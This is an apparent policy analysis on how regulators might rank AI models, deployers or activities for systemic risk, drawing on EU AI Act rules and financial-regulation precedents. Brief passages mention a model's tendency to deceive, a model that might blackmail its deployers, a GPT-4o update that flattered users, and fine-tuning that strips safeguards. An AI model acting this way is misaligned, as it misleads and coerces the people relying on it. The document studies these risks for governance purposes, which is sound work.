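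### Shared mistakes and inherited flaws

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and related models do so even more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard. It measures how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models guessing at random would agree a third of the time, but the models agreed about 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong answers, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

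On the Hugging Face questions, models with the same base architecture (the same basic design) agreed 7.6 percentage points more often than others, and models from the same company 6.6 points more often, after allowing for accuracy and other differences. On Helm, models from the same company agreed only 2.2 points more often. These results slightly favour grouping models by design over grouping them by developer, although two companies can train separate models with the same design. Two closely related Llama models from Meta agreed on 97% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

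The same researchers simulated what this might mean for job applicants. Twenty employers advertised the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every employer had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared mistakes may not explain all of the difference.

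Multiple-choice tests can also make models look more alike than they are. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) studied 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors was a preference for particular answer letters, though that pattern depended on one small model. Ali linked the slight remaining pattern partly to two pairs of nearly identical models, which fits the idea that closely related models fail together.

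Forecasts avoid the problem with answer letters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself, because two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had little else in common.

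The evidence on inherited flaws is more direct. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that weaknesses in safeguards correlated at 0.984 between small models that shared a base model, but at only 0.811 between models whose bases came from separate training runs on the same data. The models that shared a base also received almost identical further training, so derivatives that outsiders have changed more heavily may have less in common.

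According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), a model's weaknesses can pass to models fine-tuned from it, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, but a weakness that appears during fine-tuning does not pass back to the parent. A regulator that finds a flaw in a base model therefore has good reason to check its derivatives.

### How the EU designates models

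The European Union already regulates some models because of what they can do. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", though it does not rank these models. A provider is usually the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market under its own name.

A model can enter the category in two ways under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*. It qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three US state laws. Alternatively, the European Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII to the EU AI Act lists what the Commission must consider:

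- the number of parameters, which are the individual numbers in the weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing power used in training, which the Commission can estimate from cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmark results and other evidence of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
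- the number of registered end users.

Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so a model with 10,000 business users does not automatically enter the category. The last two criteria most resemble the bank score, because they reflect how many people a failure could affect. But they count only registered users, so they could greatly understate the use of a popular open-weight model.

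Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on. Publishing the weights does not exempt a provider, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. So although the Act classifies models, it still relies on companies to carry out these duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

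A provider whose model passes the compute threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out the argument that good safeguards make a model exempt. Similarly, the bank rules do not lower a bank's score for being cautious.

The threshold may need to change. It dates from 2023, and tens of models were about to pass it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Reviewing the threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April the Commission had not committed to an update.

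### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original has systemic risk, the modified version has it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the same duties. For other models, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

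If a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with systemic risk, a company that modifies it using more than a third of that, or 10²⁵ operations, becomes a provider. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff under the guidelines is instead a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Modification | Compute used | Share of original | Provider if it knows the original figure? | Provider if it does not? |
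|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on legal documents | 10²³ | 0.3% | No | No |
| Adding several languages | 5 × 10²⁴ | 17% | No | Yes |
| Extensive further training | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes | Yes |

The company that adds languages could therefore gain or lose duties depending on what the original developer discloses, even though the modified model stays the same.

As under the US state laws, a model can pass the threshold without anyone taking on the duties. If a model took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and another company adds 2.4 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. But the second company added only 30% of the original amount, less than the one-third that would normally make it a provider, and the first company's model is still below the threshold. The Commission could decide otherwise, because it treats the one-third rule as an indication and looks for a significant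 change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same extra training data takes more computing power on a larger model. It expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold at present. This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a change makes a model.

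Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a model on hate speech. The original developer did not make the change and may not know about it, so if the organisation does not count as a provider, nobody has to assess the result. Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases a risk.

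### Criticism of the EU's definition

The EU defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products and services built on a model. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that this definition is too narrow.

They object mainly to the link with the most advanced models. They point out that older and smaller models can also do widespread harm, and cite image generators that people use to make fake nude pictures. They would like to read the law more broadly, but conclude that a risk probably counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

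The standard also changes as developers release more capable models. GPT-4 might stop being one of the most advanced models when OpenAI releases GPT-4o, although GPT-4 would be no safer than before. Hacker and Holweg therefore favour a fairly fixed standard, whereas the Commission, in its guidelines, expects the required level of capability to change over time. The compute threshold reduces the problem somewhat, because a model above it stays in the category unless its provider persuades the Commission to remove it.

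A bank's score can also fall because other banks have grown, which makes some sense if the score is meant to measure the bank's share of the financial system. But a model's ability to help someone build a weapon does not decline when a better model comes out. A ranking of models would therefore do better to measure such abilities against a fixed standard, even if it measured each model's use as a share of total use.

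Hacker and colleagues also object to requiring an effect on the EU market, since discrimination or false information can do serious harm without much economic effect. They prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose rules on systemic risk apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced they are. They suggest that the AI Act should define systemic risk broadly and specify separately which models have extra duties. Legislators could still exempt small companies, for example, without implying that their models are harmless.

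### The Systemic Risk Index

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) comes close to ranking models. Its Systemic Risk Index scores 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The index uses four categories from the EU's code of practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

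The researchers gave each model the items in their original form, in several reworded forms and as part of realistic work scenarios. They left the original form out of the score because a model may have seen public benchmarks during training. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean safer answers.

Users of the index can choose an average score or a worst-case score, which counts only a model's lowest result on each item. If a model scored 100, 90 and 20 on three versions of an item, its average would be 70 and its worst case 20. Switching to the worst case lowered the models' overall scores by 14 to 37 points. Some fall is inevitable, because the lowest of several results cannot be higher than their average. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88 to 73, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72 to 36. Google's Gemma 4 31B had almost the same average as the Llama model but was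 14 points ahead in the worst case.

Users can also account for capability, since a model that will help with an attack is more dangerous if it can help effectively. The combined score is s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where s is the safety score, c is a capability score out of 100, and w is the weight on capability, from 0 to 1.

Suppose one model scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability, and a less capable model scores 60 and 20. If capability has no weight, the more capable model looks safer, by 80 to 60. If capability has a weight of one half, each model's combined score is the square root of its safety score times 100 minus its capability score. The more capable model then gets √(80 × 40), or about 57, and the less capable one gets √(60 × 80), or about 69. The order depends on a weight that someone has to choose.

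The index does not measure how widely people use a model. Two models that gave the same answers would get the same safety score even if one had 500 million users and the other had 50. In this respect the index is almost the reverse of the bank score. Regulators who wanted to rank models as they rank banks would have to add usage figures.

The tests also have weaknesses. The loss-of-control score comes from a single benchmark of forced-choice questions. One model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic graded many of the answers, and those two companies ranked highest. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges can overrate models from the same company. But when people graded about 95 of the answers, the two judges agreed with them roughly as often as the people agreed with each other.

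### What a model score can miss

Regulators would have to decide what counts as one model. Once a model's main initial training run begins, the Commission treats everything the provider does to it as development of the same model. Under that approach, the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users too much did not create a new model, so a score from the week before would still have applied to the updated version. Regulators could avoid this by retesting after each update, but developers update hosted models often.

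Merging and distillation cause further problems. A merged model has at least two parents, which may come from different companies. A distilled student model has its own weights, so a weight-based ancestry test might not link it to its teacher. Hacker and Holweg suggest that if the teacher is above a compute threshold, the law should presume that the student has similar capabilities.

Compute thresholds can also miss small reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Distillation and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make such models very capable without a huge initial training run. Hacker and Holweg point to DeepSeek's models as a sign that high thresholds may soon be obsolete. A ranking could use test results instead of computing power, and the Commission can already designate a model below the threshold. But regulators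 would first need to find and test the model, and there are far more small models than large ones.

How a model behaves also depends on the software around it. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 72 on the index's original items but 52 in the work scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 86 to 91. Real products may connect a model to email accounts, payment systems or other models, and no test of the weights alone can cover those connections.

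Hacker and colleagues distinguish four ways in which systemic risk can arise. One widely used model can fail, several models can fail together, a platform can spread a model's harmful output, or an institution such as a police force can build a model into its decisions. A model score is most useful for the first. It is less useful for a case like Grok, which produced large numbers of intimate images of people without their consent on the social network X, because that harm came from the combination of model and platform.

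People can remove the safeguards from released weights, so an open-weight model's score for safe behaviour applies only to the version that was tested. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and its hosted GPT-5.6 Sol have nearly the same worst-case scores on the index, 66 and 65, but gpt-oss-120b's score doesn't cover copies that other people have modified.

### Scoring whole families

Regulators could score the whole model family instead. They would test the base model and its most popular derivatives, and might give the family the lowest score. If the base model scored 80, a legal derivative 78 and a version without safeguards 20, the family would score 20. Publishing a risky version under another name would not improve the score. The Basel Committee similarly scores a banking group as a whole.

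But someone will probably remove the safeguards from almost any popular open-weight model. If so, most open-weight families would get similarly low scores for behaviour, and the useful differences between them would be in what the models can do and how many people use them. It is a separate question whose ranking should reflect the use of a derivative.

A family score also requires regulators to know which models belong to the family. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a method that may help. In tests, the similarity between a model and its descendants declined with each round of fine-tuning but stayed high enough to distinguish them from unrelated models. The tests with repeated fine-tuning used small image-recognition models, so it is less clear how well the method would work on language models that many people had modified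 in turn.

Even a complete record of which models were derived from which would miss some shared flaws. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public link between the two. Regulators could group this pair together by comparing models' mistakes, but that method might also put the leading developers' models in one group, because the most accurate models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them.

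## The case for ranking deployers

Two people can download the same model and create very different risks with it. The harm a flaw does depends on what the model is connected to, how many people it reaches and what it may do without supervision, all of which the deployer decides.

The harm a model causes can depend on how it is deployed, which a score for the model alone doesn't measure. Suppose an open-weight model confuses two drugs with similar names in one of every 10,000 answers about medicines. A hobbyist who runs it on a laptop and asks 20 such questions a month would see the mistake about once in 40 years. A hospital network that uses the same model to write 50,000 prescriptions a day would get about five with the wrong drug. If pharmacists had to approve every prescription and caught four out of five mistakes, about one wrong prescription a day would still get through.

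Even the type of harm can differ between deployers of the same model. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses an image-recognition model to diagnose skin cancer and a retailer that uses the same model to process returned goods. The hospital could harm patients if the model is less accurate on darker skin, while the retailer could lose money if fraudsters learn to fool it. Both deployers control how they use the model, though neither controlled how it was trained.

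### Counting a service's users

Regulators could start by counting the people each deployer reaches. The EU already does this under the Digital Services Act, whose threshold of 45 million monthly users is about a tenth of the EU's population.

One AI service has crossed that line. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot on the list (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The list now has 28 services (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to minors, users' health, elections and public security, among other things. Fines can reach 6% of a company's global annual revenue.

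The Commission called ChatGPT a hybrid service that counts as a search engine because it answers people's queries, including by searching the web, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal. The designation is based on OpenAI's own count of about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that these are only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU, because many conversations involve no search. They think it is still open whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately, though OpenAI may have to include it in the risk assessment as a "related system".

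The designation applies to the service, not the model inside it. A Commission official quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. Focusing on the service helps with open-weight models, because a company that built a search engine on a downloaded model would meet the threshold if 50 million Europeans used it, no matter who had trained the model.

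But OpenAI trained the models in ChatGPT, so the first AI deployer on the EU's list is also a leading developer. Ranking deployers by users alone might put many of the same companies at the top as ranking developers.

User numbers also leave out most of what made the hospital network dangerous. Its patients do not use the model themselves, and counting them would not show whether a pharmacist checks the prescriptions. A deployer ranking would need a second measure, such as how many important actions a model takes each day without human approval.

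Suppose regulators had both figures for each deployer in their sample, and the totals were 2 billion users and 500 million unsupervised actions a day. They could score each deployer's share of each total in basis points, as the Basel Committee does for banks.

| Deployer | Users | Score for users | Unsupervised actions a day | Score for actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | 400 million | 2,000 | 5 million | 100 | 1,050 |
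| Payment company | 20 million | 100 | 100 million | 2,000 | 1,050 |

The two companies tie, although the chatbot has 20 times as many users and the payment company would fall well short of a 45-million-user threshold. Defining an "important action" would be the hard part. A blocked payment and a changed insulin dose would count equally unless regulators gave them different weights.

### From customers to suppliers

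Financial regulators have gone further in tracing how much a service depends on its technology. UK rules require financial firms to identify their important services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and map what each relies on. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that these rules already cover AI, and that a bank using an accurate, fair and well-documented model may still be unable to operate if the model's provider goes down. In a survey published in November 2024, about three quarters of UK financial firms were using AI.

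Each firm can map its own suppliers, but it cannot tell how many other firms rely on the same ones. Suppose 40 small banks each handle 1% of a country's card payments and all use the same hosted model to check for fraud. None would rank near the top of a list of deployers, but an outage at the model's provider would leave 40% of the country's card payments unchecked for fraud.

The UK deals with this by designating "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The first designations, in July 2026, covered UK or European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (The Express Tribune, *UK to regulate cloud service providers Microsoft, Google and others*, 2026; International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). In November the Treasury added five more companies,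 including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025.

These regimes begin with what customers depend on but designate the suppliers, which is mostly an argument against ranking deployers. The danger comes from many customers relying on one company, and regulators can reduce it more easily by supervising that company than by supervising each customer. The customers still have to manage their own suppliers and plan for failures.

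If the 40 banks had instead downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, a provider outage would not affect them, but they would still share the model's flaws. They would have no contract with the developer, so regulators would probably have to learn about the shared model from the banks. Regulators therefore need information from deployers even if they rank developers or models instead.

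### What the largest companies disclose

Companies currently publish little of that information. Saeri and colleagues studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They searched 539 public documents for any acknowledgement of 24 types of AI risk. They used language models to find and classify passages, and people checked the results.

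They also assigned each company one or more of four roles. JPMorgan Chase, for example, both builds specialised AI systems and deploys AI.

| Role | Companies in the sample | Average number of risks acknowledged (top 100 only) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of general-purpose AI | 15 | 8.1 |
| Developer of specialised AI | 86 | 3.8 |
| Infrastructure provider | 33 | 4.7 |
| Deployer | 186 | 3.0 |

Of the top 100 companies, 32% did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. An estimated 62% of the top 1,000 did not, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Companies in sectors that experts considered more vulnerable to a risk were more likely to acknowledge it. Even so, top-100 companies failed to mention a risk 77% of the time when their sector was "extremely vulnerable" to it.

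In a separate survey, 272 experts had judged who was responsible for dealing with each risk. They rated deployers' responsibility for harm from interactions between AI systems at 4.7 out of 5, but only one of the 96 deployers in the top 100 acknowledged that risk. This supports paying more attention to deployers, although the same experts gave the most responsibility overall to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other governance bodies.

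A company that doesn't mention a risk may still be managing it. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported taking some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it addressed. The sample also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not publicly listed.

The finding that 93% of the companies were deployers may be the most useful one for a ranking. Regulators can learn almost nothing about how much damage a company could do from knowing that it is a deployer, so they would need figures on how each company uses AI. They would have to require companies to supply these figures, because annual reports don't provide them.

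### Deployers that modify models

Some deployers also modify the model they use, which makes them downstream developers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines the term broadly to include anyone who fine-tunes another organisation's model or builds "scaffolding" around it, meaning software that lets the model use tools or work through a long task by itself.

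Such changes can raise risk by weakening a model's safeguards or by making it more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research in which people used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, without triggering the checks meant to prevent this. Other research found that most of the methods it examined for improving a model after its initial training raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Someone with a modest budget can therefore make a model considerably more dangerous than the version its developer tested.

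Downstream developers may not realise what their modifications have done, because they often know little about how the original model was built. The original developer can't foresee every modification either. Still, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of a modification causing concrete harm, perhaps because the cause is hard to prove.

They also doubt that regulators could deal with downstream developers one by one. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models when they wrote, many of them apparently derivatives. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications, grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. Downstream developers range from individuals to multinationals, and detailed rules could drive the smaller ones out of the market or lead them to ignore the law. There may also be too few experts to assess so many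 models properly.

Williams and colleagues therefore consider selecting a subset by the size of the company, the cost of the modification, the computing power or data it took, how much more capable the model became, or how the company released it. Size is easy to measure, but they call it "not a good proxy for risk", which is a problem for a ranking that starts with the largest deployers. Removing safeguards can take very little money or computing power, so measures based on either could miss it.

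The test they suggest has three steps:

1. Is the original model already regulated? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier knowingly make a significant change to the safeguards? If so, the modifier has duties.
3. If not, does the modifier have some other reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk? Examples include a warning from the original developer, or much better results on tasks used in high-risk fields.

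Anyone the test selects would have to register with a regulator. They would then have to show either that the modification did not raise risk to an unacceptable level or that they had dealt with the risk. The table shows how the test applies to four invented cases.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| A hobbyist removes the safeguards from a regulated model | Selected at step 2 |
| A laboratory makes a regulated model much better at designing viruses | Selected at step 3 |
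| A software firm fine-tunes a regulated model on legal documents, with no sign of added risk | Not selected |
| A multinational fine-tunes a small, unregulated model for customer service | Not selected |

The test covers the hobbyist but not the multinational, whereas a ranking by size would do the reverse. But it applies only to those who modify a model. The hospital network would have no duties if it used the model unmodified, although it might count as a downstream developer if it built scaffolding to connect the model to its prescribing system.

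Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and with rules that make the original developers plan for modifications. They would have governments regulate downstream developers only if modified models still caused enough harm.

### Breadth and burden

A Texas bill, HB 1709, shows how far rules for deployers can spread. Legislators considered it until mid-March 2025, and proposals with the same basic framework have appeared in at least a dozen states. The bill would have required developers, distributors and users of AI, except small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to things like jobs, banking, healthcare or education.

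Ball and Ramakrishnan object mainly to the bill's definition of a decision, which covered small choices leading up to a larger one. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. Using a language model to help write the job description might also have required one. Their example is a small business, which the bill would apparently have exempted, but a larger employer would have faced the same problem.

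They expect such rules to slow the adoption of AI. Companies would have to answer technical questions about models that even researchers find hard to answer, and some might decide not to use AI at all. Others might leave every decision about AI to senior managers, although new general-purpose technologies tend to spread best when many people can experiment with them.

A ranking could avoid most of this because it needs to cover only the largest deployers. As with the bank score, regulators could exempt ordinary employers by asking for figures only from companies above a certain size, and could impose duties only on those with the highest scores.

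The largest deployers might still find the figures hard to produce. A bank already keeps accounts of what it has lent, but few companies are likely to have a complete record of the AI systems they use and what each is allowed to do. Regulators would also have to define "unsupervised action" narrowly, or they would end up arguing over whether social media advertisements count.

### Dangers that deployers cannot detect

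Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that some of the dangers that worry them most, such as a tendency to deceive people, would arise while a developer is training the model, and a shorter list would not change that. Deployers would generally have little ability to detect these dangers and might even be the victims. It makes little sense to rely on companies to stop a model that might blackmail them.

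Duties should go to whoever has enough control to carry them out, and deployers can limit the damage from a fault even when they cannot see it. The hospital network cannot tell whether its model has a hidden tendency to deceive, but it can require a pharmacist to approve prescriptions and keep a way to prescribe without the model.

Deployers may also notice some faults before the developer does. Shelby describes a lender that starts serving a new group of customers. Its model still scores every application on time, so nothing appears broken, but the scores become less and less accurate. The lender can detect this by checking who is applying and whether the scores still match the results. A developer whose model the lender had downloaded would have neither set of records.

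This kind of monitoring works for gradual mistakes. It would probably miss a model that behaved well for years and then did something harmful in a rare situation. Only the developer, or someone else able to study the model closely, would have much chance of finding such a problem in advance.

### Small deployers that can do great harm

Ranking only the largest deployers makes sense if the damage a deployer can do grows with its size, as is roughly true of banks. A bank with 0.01% of the system's assets is unlikely to cause the rest of the system to fail unless many similar banks fail with it.

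It is much less true of AI. Suppose five people download a capable model, remove its safeguards and use it to plan an attack with a biological weapon. Their deployment has only five users and the model takes no important actions by itself, so the group would score almost zero on both measures above. The danger comes from the information the model can provide and what the group intends to do, and neither depends on how widely the group uses the model.

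The group would not send regulators its figures either. The EU relied on OpenAI to declare how many people used ChatGPT search, which works because a company with millions of customers can't easily hide. Criminals can run a downloaded model without telling anyone. A duty to register, such as the one Williams and colleagues suggest, might give prosecutors an extra charge once the criminals were caught, but it would not help the police find them.

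Lowering the cutoff would not solve the problem. The group would score below almost every clinic and law office in the country, so regulators would have to cover all of those to reach it. The scheme would then be even broader than HB 1709, and the group still would not file.

A deployer ranking could also give some protection against malicious users by identifying their most damaging targets. If a few companies let AI systems handle a large share of a country's payments or prescriptions, a criminal who tricked or disabled those systems could do a great deal of harm. Regulators could require these companies to defend themselves better, whichever model the criminal used. That would help against fraud and cyberattacks, but much less against a biological weapon, which would not need to go through any deployer on the list.

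## The case for targeting activities instead of ranking firms

An asset manager can direct a trillion dollars while owning very little itself, because the money belongs to investors and sits in funds the manager runs. The manager's own accounts are therefore a poor measure of how much damage it could do. When financial regulators tried to extend their ranking of banks to asset managers, they struggled to decide what to score, and they postponed the ranking to work on rules for activities. A similar approach to AI would place duties on anyone who takes a step such as publishing a model's weights.

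### Funds or managers

In January 2014 the FSB and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together securities regulators, proposed ways to identify nonbanks whose failure would disrupt the global financial system. Under the FSB's *Assessment Methodologies for Identifying Non-Bank Non-Insurer Global Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2014), regulators would have assessed investment funds individually. A fund's exposure to the rest of the financial system comes from its investments. A fund is also usually a separate legal entity, so the manager's creditors cannot claim its assets. Regulators in the United States and Europe were already starting to collect some data on individual funds.

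As with banks, the indicators were meant to measure how much damage a fund's failure would do, not how likely it was to fail. But the data varied between countries, and confidentiality rules covered much of it. The FSB therefore expected national regulators to use the indicators mainly to guide their own judgement, not to put every fund on a common scale.

It also asked for views on four other approaches:

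- Families of funds. One manager may run several funds with similar strategies. Each may be too small to matter, but together they could be large enough to.
- Managers alone. The manager itself carries out some risky business, such as lending securities, and can suffer a breakdown in its systems or a scandal.
- Managers together with their funds. The manager sets the investment strategy and risk controls for all its funds, and a loss of confidence in one could lead investors to leave the others.
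- Activities. Regulators would ask which practices create risk, instead of which organisations do.

Suppose a manager has $5 billion of its own assets and runs 15 funds of $80 billion each, all with a similar strategy. The 2014 proposal would have examined funds with at least $100 billion, so none of these would have qualified. A year later, the regulators considered thresholds for managers of $100 billion in their own assets or $1 trillion under management. This manager would meet only the second, because its funds total $1.2 trillion.

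| What regulators measure | Amount | Large enough to examine? |
|---|---|---|
| Each fund | $80 billion | No |
| The family of funds | $1.2 trillion | Yes, if the threshold for a single fund applied |
| The manager's own assets | $5 billion | No |
| All the assets it manages | $1.2 trillion | Yes |

### Funds and models

A fund is most like a single model, because a fund's exposures come from what it holds and a model's abilities and flaws come largely from its weights. Regulators can examine either without judging the whole company behind it.

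A family of funds is like a family of AI models in that several small members can add up to one large shared risk. But one manager runs all the funds, while derivative models may have unrelated owners.

The events of August 2007 may be a closer parallel. Several hedge funds that traded by mathematical rules had bought similar shares. When some sold to raise cash, prices fell, and others had to sell too. The funds belonged to different firms, so a regulator who grouped them by manager would have missed the connection. The FSB suggested that regulators might later assess similar funds across several managers, much as an AI regulator might group models that make the same mistakes even though different companies built them.

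Scoring an AI developer on its own is like scoring an asset manager on its own. The best argument for doing either is that some risks, such as those from careless security, stay with the company whatever happens to its products.

The remaining unit is the manager with all its funds, which corresponds to a developer with everything anyone has built on its models. The argument for this broad unit is that one company's decisions affect all of it. A developer chooses the training data and the original safeguards, and a bad choice can affect thousands of products. But a manager keeps deciding what its funds buy, while a developer that has published a model has no control over what other people build from it. The comparison works better for products that run on a hosted model, which the developer still controls.

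Unlike copied weights, a fund also has accounts, a legal owner for its assets, and a manager who can often limit or suspend withdrawals if too many investors ask for their money at once. In the United States and the European Union, a separate custodian must hold the assets. The manager can also close the fund and return what is left. According to the FSB, an average of 291 US mutual funds a year closed this way between 2000 and 2012, and none of these closures disrupted the wider market.

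Scoring funds made sense partly because a regulator who found a dangerous fund would know whom to call. An AI regulator could give a published model a very high risk score and still have no one to call about most of its copies.

### Why regulators turned to activities

Most respondents to the 2014 proposal wanted regulators to score only funds, but they also thought that managers' activities mattered. FSB and IOSCO's *Assessment Methodologies for Identifying Non-Bank Non-Insurer Global Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (March 2015) revised the plan, keeping a method for funds and adding a separate one for managers. Regulators could list a fund without its manager, or a manager without any of its funds.

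The method for asset managers covered what each one did besides investing clients' money. Some managers guarantee clients against losses from securities lending. Others sell pricing services or risk management software that the rest of the industry may depend on. Respondents argued that managers are easy to replace, since clients can move to another firm while the custodian keeps the assets. The FSB and IOSCO agreed this was generally true of managing money, but thought services like these might be harder to replace.

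Separate lists of models and developers would also suit AI fairly well. A small laboratory's dangerous model could be listed without listing the laboratory itself. A company that kept its best model for internal use could be listed as a developer even if none of its released models were dangerous.

The 2015 revision also put more emphasis on leverage, meaning investment with borrowed money or through derivatives that have a similar effect. It cited Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. The US Government Accountability Office had concluded that the fund could take such large positions mainly because its lenders and trading partners did not enforce their own risk standards. This is a good argument for regulating an activity, because a rule about lending to hedge funds would have applied to every lender, and regulators would not have needed to identify the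 dangerous fund in advance.

In July 2015 the FSB postponed the whole project until it had studied asset management activities and decided what rules they needed (FSB, 2015). It would then finish the method for scoring funds and managers, which would cover "residual" risks that industry-wide rules could not deal with. In January 2017 it published 14 recommendations on these activities, including some on funds that promise quick withdrawals but hold assets that take time to sell. It does not appear to have finished the scoring method since.

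### The US proposal

The United States has gone back and forth on the same question. Its Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can designate a nonbank for supervision by the Federal Reserve. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary.

On 25 March 2026 FSOC voted unanimously to propose new guidance that puts activities before firms. It would largely restore guidance from 2019, which FSOC had replaced in 2023. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, describes a process with two steps before FSOC considers any particular company:

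1. FSOC looks across the financial system for products, activities or practices that could threaten its stability. It asks what might trigger a problem, how the problem would spread, what it would do to the financial system, and whether it could harm the wider economy.
2. FSOC takes the problem to the agencies that already regulate the activity and asks what they will do about it and by when. If their response is inadequate, it can publicly recommend stricter rules, but it cannot force them to act.

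FSOC would consider designating a company only if these steps did not deal with the risk. It would have to show that the benefits of designation justified the costs. It would also have to assess how likely the company was to get into serious trouble, which the regulators who score banks do not do. The company and its regulators would get a chance to fix the problem, normally within 180 days, before FSOC began an in-depth review.

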